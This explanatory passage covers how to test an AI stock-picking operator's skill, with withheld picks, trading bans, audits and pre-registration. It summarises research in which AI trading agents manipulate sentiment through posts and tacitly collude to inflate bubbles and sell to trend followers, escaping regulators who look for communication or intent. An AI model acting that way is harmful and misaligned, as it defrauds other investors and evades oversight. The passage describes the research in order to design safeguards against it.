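An operator who bought the published picks just before publication and sold them at the close of day 2 would have made about 3.0% before costs. The same trades in random picks would have made 2.9%, assuming followers bought them just as eagerly, so the operator's trading profits are not evidence of skill. Those profits come mostly from followers who buy late.

An AI could learn to do this by itself. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) studied a simulated trading agent that also controls a language model, which posts to a feed other traders read. Such an agent has a reason to choose its words for their effect on the price.

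Research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji suggests that AI speculators can mislead other investors even without publishing anything. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains their simulations. Each speculator is a program that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each market situation and updates it after every trade. In the version with planning, the programs also account for how their trades will affect later conditions. The market includes trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising.

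When an asset becomes more valuable, the speculators, which are trading programs, push its price beyond its new value. Trend followers buy, and the speculators sell to them as the price comes back down. The speculators coordinate without communicating, and Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles to this. The plan stops being in each speculator's interest once the bubble is large, and the others find it hard to punish a defector if no large bubble forms. The speculators overcome these obstacles with rules that respond when prices cross certain thresholds, and they settle on such strategies when trend following is strong.

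Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because the programs cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. But the simulated market is simplified, and real trend followers may be fewer or more cautious. The simulations show that AI speculators can learn this behaviour, but they don't measure how common it is.

Trend followers respond to prices, so they can trade a pick without seeing the forecast. Sealing a pick therefore doesn't protect the withheld group if the operator's own AI is trading in it. If that trading, and the trend followers it attracted, still held up the prices of the withheld picks by 1% on day 40, the evaluator would estimate a skill of 1.6% instead of 0.6%. The simulated speculators' trades would also produce a price chart resembling that of a pick that mixed real information with price pressure, since the price rises too far and then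 falls only part of the way back.

Besides banning staff trading, the operator must therefore prevent its trading systems from trading any share on the list, published or withheld, until the end of the 40 days. An independent auditor needs to check the accounts. The ban has to cover the trades themselves because, as Goldstein notes, regulators usually look for communication or intent, and these programs coordinate without either.

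### Registering the plan

The operator should put all these commitments in a dated plan and deposit it with an outside body before the first pick, a practice known as *pre-registration*. For the invented evaluation, the plan would specify the model version, the eligible shares, the matching method, the source of the lottery numbers, and how to treat a pick if another company takes it over on day 15. It would set the two-day difference between the groups as the main test of influence, and the withheld picks' 40-day return as the main test of skill.

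The plan must also fix the number of picks. If an evaluator checks for significance at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result in either direction, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. The operator should also agree beforehand that the evaluator will publish the results whatever they are. Otherwise the operator could commission several evaluations and release only the most flattering one.
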